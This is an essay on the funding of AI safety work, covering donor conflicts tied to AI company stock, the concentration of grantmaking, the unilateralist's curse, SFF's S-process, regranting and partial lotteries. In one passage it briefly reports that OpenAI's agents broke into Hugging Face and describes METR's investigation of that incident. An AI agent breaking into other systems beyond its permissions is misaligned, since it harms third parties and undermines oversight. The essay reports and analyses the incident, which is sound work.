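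Some grantees refuse money from AI company employees to stay independent. METR no longer accepts donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Its founder, Beth Barnes, had earlier written in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from individual employees as long as they were not senior decision-makers and together supplied less than half its funding. The stricter rule does METR little harm for now, because it has struggled to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised. A small group with few other donors would find it much harder to refuse these donations.

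### Do company ties affect which projects get money?

Holly Elmore makes the most direct accusation. She is executive director of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, and she says Coefficient doesn't fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Transformer reported the accusation even though Coefficient is its primary funder, so Coefficient's funding evidently doesn't stop every grantee from airing complaints about it.

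Coefficient could have turned PauseAI US down for many other reasons. Staff may doubt that public campaigns work, or think a pause would be a mistake. Moskovitz is also wary of grantees whose conduct might reflect on him, which would count against a protest group even if he had no connection to Anthropic. We would expect a refusal under any of these explanations, so we can't tell from the refusal which is correct.

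*Who Funds the Watchdogs* strongly criticises the links between funders and companies but finds no evidence that Karnofsky's job at Anthropic directly influenced Coefficient's grants. The essay is anonymous and gets some of Coefficient's totals wrong, so its failure to find evidence is, by itself, only a weak reason to think there was no influence. No other published account documents any grant that Coefficient made or refused because of a company tie.

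Outsiders would have trouble finding such a grant if it existed, since rejected applications and investigators' lists of conflicts are private. They could compare Coefficient's support for Anthropic's critics before and after 2021, or before and after Karnofsky's move in January 2025. But in 2025 Coefficient also gained a new technical team and more than tripled its technical giving, so a change in that support could have several causes.

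Any bias is more likely to come from shared views than from money. Two of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers in 2017 lived with the person running it, and one of them, Dario Amodei, went on to run Anthropic. Someone who has argued about AI with the Amodeis for ten years may find Anthropic's case for its approach persuasive without owning any shares. Moving the shares to a nonprofit does not address this kind of bias.

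Employees who donate their own Anthropic stock will have a clearer financial conflict. If a campaign stopped the company from training larger models, their remaining shares would lose value. One commenter quoted by Transformer predicted that such donors would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Critics also see motivated reasoning in Karnofsky's argument for helping companies do more to reduce risk without slowing them down.

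He may be right that companies adopt cheap safety measures more readily than expensive ones. A donor who agreed with him would sooner fund better testing than a campaign for a pause, whether or not they held Anthropic stock. The new donors' grants will therefore also be hard to interpret. Grants from them to groups that want to restrict Anthropic would be informative, because they would go against the donors' financial interest.

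### Who investigated OpenAI's agents, and who paid

Funders can also influence what grantees say about a company. The investigation of OpenAI's agents, which broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, is a useful case because its funding and permissions came from different sources.

METR ran the investigation. Two of its staff, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, worked with Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt, who was under contract to METR, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a repost of the start of METR's report. Redwood's part was therefore less direct than TNW suggested when it described Redwood as one of two organisations that OpenAI brought in. METR said it took no payment from OpenAI for the assessment, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

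OpenAI did contribute in kind by covering the cost of the AI models the researchers used to read the agents' records. METR estimated that this would have cost about $400,000 at OpenAI's ordinary prices.

Coefficient's connection was indirect. It awarded Redwood $36.6 million in November 2025 for research on controlling AI systems and on models that only pretend to accept their training. The incident happened eight months later, so the grant can't have been intended for the investigation. METR lists Schmidt Sciences, Astralis, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Longview's pooled funds and SFF among its supporters, but not Coefficient, although the list ends with "many others". The organisation METR grew out of received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022. Two of the three investigators also had close ties to Coefficient. Greenblatt worked for Redwood, and Cotra had worked at Open Philanthropy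 and sat on Redwood's board. Greenblatt now appears on METR's staff list.

These ties give little reason to suspect the report of leniency towards OpenAI. Coefficient's main donors own none of OpenAI and have invested in a rival AI company, so any influence from their interests would more likely have made the report harsher. Berger did not dispute the arrangement when Semafor asked about it. He described philanthropy as a stopgap until regulators are ready, and noted that government AI institutes have struggled to keep staff.

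OpenAI's control over access was a more serious problem. It first gave the researchers two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for six days in all. It could also redact the report, although METR said the report noted any redactions important to its conclusions. In the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one reader praised the researchers but refused to call the report independent, because OpenAI could deny them access or free use of its models next time. Another pointed out that an outside report with limits was still much better than OpenAI's account alone.

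In November 2026 OpenAI chose METR as one of four outside assessors, so METR had not lost its access over the August report. OpenAI acknowledged that under the new terms METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that OpenAI may also withhold information from Apollo Research, another of the assessors, and choose which staff Apollo can interview. Mother Jones isn't neutral either, since its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

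A similar investigation of Anthropic would involve the donors' conflicts more directly. METR accepts money that SFF recommends, and Tallinn, one of SFF's main backers, led Anthropic's first funding round. METR's ban on employee donations doesn't explicitly cover gifts from outside investors, though its general policy is to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its assessments.

SaferAI's published ratings are already a test of this kind of conflict. The nonprofit, which scores 12 AI companies on their safety practices, relies mainly on Tallinn's money, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. He is also an observer on Anthropic's board, and an Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board and comments on its rating method. Anthropic consistently ranks first, but SaferAI has lowered the company's score three times, from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5.

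The downgrades suggest that Tallinn's money doesn't protect Anthropic from bad marks. The top ranking is harder to interpret, because Anthropic may deserve it. An outsider could reapply SaferAI's published criteria without knowing which company each set of documents came from, and see whether the order changed. Until someone does that, the ranking can't show whether the funding caused bias.

The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in February 2026 calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky has pointed out that many Anthropic employees are socially close to the AI safety community and "could be a major source of donations" to nonprofits that might serve as reviewers. A reviewer might therefore own no shares in Anthropic but depend on donations from people who do. METR's refusal of employee donations is the clearest response so far, but only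 organisations that can raise enough money elsewhere can do the same.

### Budgets that rise and fall with AI shares

A grantee that speaks freely can still lose its budget when share prices fall. In early 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, Transformer estimated that the founders' 80% pledge was worth about $37.8 billion. By November the same pledge was worth $112 billion. A fall in the share price would shrink it just as fast.

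TNW argues that this ties independent scrutiny of AI to the companies' valuations. If AI shares fell, the budget for examining AI would shrink just as the case for examining it grew stronger. A donor who gives a fixed percentage of a portfolio of AI stock would indeed give less, but whether the case for scrutiny would grow stronger depends on why the shares fell. If a catastrophic accident caused the crash, the field would need more money while receiving less. If investors had decided that the models were less useful than they had hoped, companies might build fewer powerful systems, leaving less to examine.

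If AI shares fall, the size of the cut in funding depends on how much of the field's money comes from them. Suppose a field receives $1.5 billion a year from donors whose wealth is in AI stock and $1.5 billion from everyone else, and each donor gives a fixed percentage of their assets each year. If AI stock falls by 60%, the first group gives $600 million and the total drops from $3 billion to $2.1 billion, a cut of 30%. But a crash that large would probably lower the value of other technology companies too. If the second group's assets also fell by 20%, it would give $1.2 billion and the total would drop to $1.8 billion, a cut of 40%.

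With this kind of risk, a grantee would lose future income but could keep what it had already received, whereas FTX's grantees had to worry about losing both. Jeff Kaufman, who directs a biosecurity project and predicted the Anthropic windfall, told Transformer that past gifts could not be clawed back, because employees earned their shares legitimately.

Donors can reduce the risk by selling shares early and putting the cash in a donor-advised fund, where it will still be available if Anthropic's share price collapses. Most employees can't do this until spring 2027. Anthropic also makes its matching gifts in its own stock, so recipients have to sell it before the money is safe. Donors who expect the company to keep growing will be tempted to wait, and many apparently do. Before the listing, buyers reportedly had trouble finding employees willing to sell.

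## Ways to add checks, and what each one costs

Donors with new AI money could build a second grantmaker as large as Coefficient Giving instead of giving Coefficient the money and doubling its size. Jack Lewars, who runs an advisory firm for major donors, argued in July 2026 that this would be better. Donors could build a second grantmaker without Coefficient's consent, whereas a lottery for its grants or an outside review of them would need its cooperation.

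### One large grantmaker or two

Lewars compares Coefficient to a monopsony, a market with a single buyer. A programme officer's uncertain judgement can almost determine whether a grantee survives. He has sat in strategy meetings where staff asked what Coefficient would think of a plan. He also doubts that one organisation can handle every size of grant well, because a $100,000 grant to a new group and a $100 million grant need different timelines, checks and tolerance of failure.

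Lewars uses Warren Buffett as a cautionary example. In 2006, Buffett pledged most of his giving to the Gates Foundation instead of starting his own. This saved overhead, but Lewars thinks a separate foundation of similar size would have reduced the damage from any scandal and brought in other views. Buffett later excluded the Gates Foundation from his legacy, and in July 2026 he left it out of his mid-year gifts for the first time. Lewars doesn't claim that worries about concentration were Buffett's main reason, so the example mostly shows that a donor can change his mind.

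Lewars also doubted that Coefficient could spend a windfall quickly. His rough rule was that no large grantmaker can more than double its giving in a year. Yet Coefficient's giving to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding is on track to almost triple in 2026, and on 23 July it raised its commitment to GiveWell for the year from $175 million to $1 billion. The AI giving and the GiveWell commitment alone add up to about twice what Coefficient directed to all causes in 2025. But GiveWell still has to find programmes for its $1 billion, and Coefficient reached its AI total partly by shortening investigations. Lewars may have underestimated how fast Coefficient could increase its giving, but he may have been right that doing so would strain it.

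He concedes that new grantmakers would compete for the few experienced staff, make worse grants at first and sometimes pay twice for the same project. They would also add little variety if they hired people who think alike. Lewars replies that good recruits exist outside effective altruism, including many of the roughly 260,000 aid workers who recently lost their jobs. This answer works better for global health than for AI safety, where a grantmaker may have to judge whether a theory of neural networks deserves $10 million.

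Lewars would gain if donors spread their money more widely. Besides advising donors, he manages a global health fund that spends about $3 million a year, and he would like that to grow to between $50 million and $100 million. He discloses this and tells readers to discount his advice accordingly. Coefficient Giving has the opposite interest, but it says it is glad that Longview and AISTOF advise donors independently of it.

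### How more funders change the errors

Suppose each funder wrongly rejects a good project 40% of the time and wrongly backs a harmful one 10% of the time. Suppose also that funders judge independently and a project needs only one of them. With three funders, a good project goes unfunded only if all three reject it, which happens 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4% of the time. A harmful project goes ahead if any of them backs it, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 27%.

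| Independent funders | Good project goes unfunded | Harmful project gets funded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% |
| 2 | 16% | 19% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 27% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 41% |
| 15 | almost never | 79% |

The value of extra funders depends on how common harmful projects are and how much damage they do. Suppose applicants propose nine good projects for every harmful one. Going from one funder to three is worthwhile unless a harmful project does more than about 18 times as much damage as a good one does good. Going from three funders to five is worthwhile only if it does less than about 3.5 times as much, because three funders already miss few good projects while the risk of a harmful grant keeps rising.

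Lewars expects fewer than 15 grantmakers in Coefficient's class and finds that number reassuring. With these invented error rates, 15 grantmakers would be far too many for any research that could do serious harm.

If all three funders rely on the same judgement, they miss a good project 40% of the time and back a harmful one 10% of the time, just as a single funder would. If they share a judgement on half the projects and judge the rest independently, these figures are about 23% and 19%. Three foundations that all hire from Coefficient, or all take its advice, would therefore be a weaker check than three independent ones.

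### The unilateralist's curse

The rising risk in the last column of the table is an instance of the *unilateralist's curse*. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes it as a problem for well-meaning people who can each act alone. In 1859 many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, and it took only one, a grazier named Thomas Austin, who thought a few would do little harm. The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

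In their model, each person estimates a project's value with independent random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If each person has probability *p* of mistaking a bad project for a good one, the probability that at least one of *N* people does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the project's true value is −1. Each person wrongly acts about 16% of the time, but with four people the chance that at least one acts is about half. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased towards action. The project goes ahead whenever the most optimistic estimate is positive, and the most optimistic of several estimates is usually too high.

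Bostrom and colleagues suggest three kinds of remedy. The most obvious is for the people involved to share their evidence and reasoning, but they may still disagree afterwards, and sometimes sharing the information is itself dangerous.

Funders can also correct their own estimates of a project's value. A funder who finds that nobody else wants to support a project should treat this as evidence of having overestimated it. In one version of the model, a lone funder should act on any estimate above zero, but each funder's threshold should rise to 0.54 if two could act and to 1 if four could. Funders can make this correction without talking to one another, but they need to know roughly how many others could have paid.

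The remaining remedy is to keep one's opinion but let someone else decide, which the paper sums up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Funders might follow an existing law, hold a majority vote, or act on their best guess of how such a vote would go. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its dangers together. The pause held until a conference the following February produced guidelines.

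Bostrom and colleagues show that a group loses its bias towards action, known as the unilateralist's curse, if only its tallest member may act. Lewars is therefore not quite right that none of their paper's remedies gives power to a single decision-maker. Bostrom and colleagues don't recommend the tallest-person rule, because nothing protects the group from that person's own mistakes and few people would accept it. A dominant funder similarly avoids the curse, but nobody else can make up for its errors.

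Under a majority vote, the three funders in the earlier example would back a harmful project only 2.8% of the time, but they would miss a good one 35% of the time, almost as often as a single funder. Funders could instead vote only on research that might help someone build a weapon or a more dangerous AI system, and decide separately on everything else. Every funder would have to take part, since one who ignored the vote could still fund the project.

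The main objection to this kind of deference is historical. Bostrom and colleagues admit that mavericks have brought about much progress, and that a vote among people with access to the Pentagon Papers would probably have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their paper, emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the mavericks who were right better than those who were wrong, and that excessive deference to authority may have offset the curse in the past. In AI safety, the objection is strongest for ordinary research, where a bad grant mostly wastes money, and much weaker for work that nobody could take back once it was published.

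Coordination could also strengthen groups that are already powerful, as Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas warned in a 2013 draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, and a vote among funders would increase that risk. Funders who agree not to fund dangerous research could also agree not to fund a critic, and an applicant they all refused would have no other source of money. This is a reason for funders to tell one another about specific dangers but otherwise decide separately.

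### The S-process

SFF's S-process, which Jaan Tallinn has used for most of his grants, gives a donor judgements from several evaluators without requiring them to agree. Each evaluator states, for each applicant, how much good another dollar would do at every level of funding (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). This value is highest for the first dollar and falls to zero when more money would be useless. A program then goes through the evaluators in turn, giving each one's next sum to the applicant where that evaluator values it most, given what the applicant has already received.

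The evaluators look at the result, vote on which applicants to discuss, and revise their numbers after the discussion. Donors similarly estimate how much they would value giving each evaluator another dollar to allocate. The donors can adjust the amounts at the end.

Suppose Ana and Ben each have $200,000 to split between a theory group and a benchmark project. The table shows how much each person values each additional $100,000, on their own scale.

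| | Theory group: Ana | Theory group: Ben | Benchmark: Ana | Benchmark: Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $100,000 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Second $100,000 | 7 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Third $100,000 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Fourth $100,000 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 6 |

Ana goes first and gives $100,000 to the theory group, which she values at 9, compared with 5 for the benchmark. Ben gives $100,000 to the benchmark. On her next turn, Ana values a second payment to the theory group at 7 and a second payment to the benchmark at 4, so she gives the theory group another $100,000. Ben gives the benchmark another $100,000, and each project ends up with $200,000.

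A committee that averaged the two opinions would have given the benchmark $300,000 and the theory group $100,000. A committee that required both evaluators to approve would have given the theory group nothing. The S-process therefore protects projects that one evaluator strongly favors and the others don't understand, which a consensus panel tends not to fund. SFF says it designed the process to do this.

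The same feature exposes it to the unilateralist's curse. If Ben scored the theory group at zero because he thought its work was dangerous, Ana's money would still go to the group. SFF lets evaluators publicly disown a grant, which it then marks with an asterisk, but none did so in the second round of 2023. Evaluators also tend to discuss the applicants they disagree about, so Ben would at least have a chance to persuade Ana.

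The process adds judges, but the donor still makes the final decision and does not have to answer to them. If the donor trusted only Ben, the benchmark would get all $400,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says donors need not be limited by the results. In 2023 Tallinn gave $1 million to Max Tegmark's group at MIT before the round had finished, and the evaluators later recommended $223,000.

SFF's 2023 round provides some evidence that different evaluators reach different decisions with the same donor's money. Tallinn was also the largest donor to Lightspeed Grants, which ran at the same time with different evaluators and similar applicants. Lightspeed recommended about $16,000 for the Center for AI Safety, while SFF recommended $893,000. The difference doesn't show which recommendation was right, and the comparison is imperfect because SFF's evaluators saw Lightspeed's decisions before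 making their own.

### Lightcone Commons

Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026) opened a version of the S-process to any donor who gives away at least $100,000 a year. Donors rank the evaluators they trust or the projects they like, and can bring their own evaluator. When several donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. If one would pay up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 and the second donor covers the rest.

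The platform creates one small obligation that private donors seldom have. Each donor must lock in an allocation that the other participants can see, and send the money within two months. Lightcone says it will permanently exclude anyone who fails to pay. In Bovens's terms, the donor has a forum and faces a consequence, but only for failing to pay as promised, not for making a foolish grant.

Habryka also dropped SFF's rules that evaluators must attend meetings and read every application, and that applicants must first get a small advance grant to compete on equal terms. He didn't want special tracks either, whereas the *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* lists separate Freedom and Fairness tracks and rounds on themes such as animal welfare and climate change.

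Users pay a 5% fee on top of their grants, with discounts for large donors. The platform gets 3% and the evaluator gets 2%, so an evaluator who allocates $2 million would earn $40,000. This rewards evaluators for attracting donors' trust, and Lightcone encourages them to earn it by explaining their reasoning. But their fee is the same whether the grants turn out well or badly.

Habryka suggests that a donor with no trusted evaluator spend about ten hours reading. Applicants wait about two months on average after the first round, longer than Coefficient's quickest grantees. Habryka hopes monthly rounds will cut this to two or three weeks. Donors can also give individuals a budget for immediate grants. If the next round allocates money to the same project, the first part of that money refills the budget.

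Tallinn and Moskovitz supplied about 62% of the $24 million that Lightcone tentatively listed for the first round, and Tallinn's $10 million depended on others giving as much. The evaluators are more independent of Coefficient than the money is, and they include Habryka, one of Coefficient's harshest critics. But Habryka picks most of the evaluators, and many of them come from the same community as the field's existing funders. Two of them lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

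Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, called it a strong implementation of an urgently needed idea. He has served as an SFF evaluator four times and is a paid evaluator on the new platform, so he knows the method well but isn't neutral. Recommendations from the first round were due around 23 October 2026, and Lightcone does not appear to have published a list of the grants. Even with a list, it would take years to tell whether the grants were better than Coefficient's.

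### Regranting and pooled funds

Regranting lets individuals spend a donor's money without a committee. Manifund, the best-known example in AI safety, made 234 grants in 2025 totaling about $6 million, an average of about $26,000 each. Coefficient's AI grants that year averaged about $1.8 million. Regrantors can therefore reach people whose work is too new or too small for a large funder to investigate, and Manifund can pay within days.

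Regranting is quick because only the donor and the regrantor have to agree, but this also exposes it to the curse. Manifund publishes its grants and discussions, so others can at least see a regrantor's reasons and object. There is little evidence that regrantors choose well, partly because nobody has compared their grants with similar projects that got no money.

In 2023, SFF's speculation grantors, who have individual budgets and can make grants before a round ends, gave MATS $885,000. The evaluators in the SFF and Lightspeed rounds then recommended a combined total of only about $346,000, so by their standards the early grant was far too generous. But MATS later became Berger's main example of what early money can achieve. This suggests that individual grantmakers can sometimes see value that panels miss, though one success is weak evidence, and the same freedom to act alone could have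 led someone to overpay for a failure.

In a pooled fund, several donors let one team choose the grants. This helps donors who have no time to choose, and because grantees don't depend on any single donor, they lose less funding if one leaves. A pooled fund can also act alone, as AISTOF did on technical research.

But pooling money also means fewer people decide how to spend it. If ten donors who would have made different choices all join one fund, the field gets more stable funding but loses up to nine opinions on what to support. Pooling also hides who gave the money, which is partly why Coefficient Giving typically advises individual donors on AI safety instead.

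### Limits on one funder's share

Many of Coefficient's top grantees already protect themselves by limiting one funder's share of their budget. If the limit is half, a grantee can accept one dollar from Good Ventures for each dollar it raises elsewhere. If the limit is one third, it can accept only 50 cents. Coefficient has occasionally made the arrangement explicit by offering to match other donors' gifts one for one.

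This limit addresses the risk that matters most to a grantee, sudden collapse, and only the grantee has to adopt it. But a project that needed approval from one funder now needs it from several. In the example with three funders, a laboratory doing good work will still fail to get its money 35% of the time if it requires two of them, and 78% of the time if it requires all three. A strict limit therefore suits an established group that many funders admire, but could stop an unusual project that only one funder understands.

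A limit on one donor's share can also make a loss of other funding worse. Suppose a laboratory spends $10 million a year, half of it from Good Ventures, and the other donors cut their giving from $5 million to $3 million. If the laboratory limits Good Ventures to half its budget, it can accept only $3 million from Good Ventures, so its budget falls by $4 million rather than $2 million. The laboratory could suspend the limit for a year or two, but it would then depend on Good Ventures just when it had the fewest alternatives.

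Limits on funding from one source work only if the grantee counts donors rather than grantmakers. One reader of Habryka's announcement pointed out that it would be odd for a Coefficient grant to count as a match for Moskovitz's money from Lightcone. METR refuses donations from AI company employees, but that addresses a different problem and would still let it depend heavily on one acceptable donor.

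There is little evidence on whether limits change what grantees do. FAR.AI has several funders, which shows that a well-regarded group can spread its risk, but such a group could probably have resisted a dominant funder anyway.

### Partial lotteries

Some proposals lose because the funder can't judge them well enough. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025) reports that a small grant programme received 654 applications, made 42 awards, and turned down some great ideas because it couldn't evaluate them in enough depth to feel comfortable. Under a partial lottery, a funder would first reject incompetent, fraudulent or dangerous proposals, then draw winners at random from those it couldn't rank.

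A funder can adopt a lottery without anyone else's agreement, and drawing names takes less time than ranking proposals. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used this method for a class of exploratory grants since 2013, so it is practical. Avin's simulation suggests that a reserve for unfamiliar work helps a field explore, but the simulation doesn't include harmful projects. In AI safety, screeners would have to catch those projects, and they are most likely to misjudge unfamiliar work.

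A lottery also gives a funder evidence of what its money changed, which ordinary grantmaking can't. Because chance alone separates winners from losers, the funder could compare the two groups a few years later. Suppose half of the winners and 30% of the losers go on to do useful work. That gap would be hard to distinguish from luck with 40 people in each group, but fairly convincing with 100. With 5% of its 2025 AI grants, about $20 million, Coefficient could have made some 200 awards of $100,000.

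The drawback of a lottery is that it ignores what the grantmaker knows. Karnofsky's hits-based approach depends on someone being excited about an idea for reasons that others can't yet see, and a random draw gives that person's conviction no weight. Limiting the lottery to a small reserve for proposals that divide or baffle the staff would lose little of this knowledge. Nobody has published a test of such a reserve in AI safety.

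### Outside reviews and government money

A commissioned review examines a funder's past results, which adding more funders doesn't ensure. The funder has to agree to the review and pay for it. It also has to promise in advance to publish the findings if the review is to give outsiders any leverage. Such a review can report an expensive failure, as the Gates Foundation's evaluation of its teaching programme did.

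Reviewers who meet every few years, as HHMI's do, don't have to slow down individual grants, and they could look at a sample of rejected proposals as well as funded ones. The more likely drawback, which Karnofsky feared, is that staff start avoiding grants that would be hard to defend.

Reviewers with no stake in Coefficient's money would be as hard to find as independent reviewers were for Kochi in malaria research. A panel could draw half its members from related fields such as computer security and statistics. They would know less about AI safety but have less to lose. Smaller funders could also commission reviews of the grants Coefficient has published, though they couldn't see the rejected applications.

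Funding work jointly with governments would add a partner that answers to a legislature and auditors. The British government's Alignment Project already includes private partners such as Schmidt Sciences and Anthropic. Officials and donors must both agree to such a programme, government procurement rules and eligibility limits apply, and a change of minister can end it. A donor who pays half the cost may also steer what a public agency studies.

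Much depends on whether the government and the donor must agree on each grant or can fund projects separately. Suppose, as before, that each rejects 40% of good projects, and that each approves 10% of harmful ones. If both must approve, 36% of good projects and 1% of harmful ones get funded. If either can fund a project alone, those figures rise to 84% and 19%. Joint approval therefore suits research that could do serious damage, and separate budgets are better for everything else. HHMI and the NIH have mostly funded research separately.
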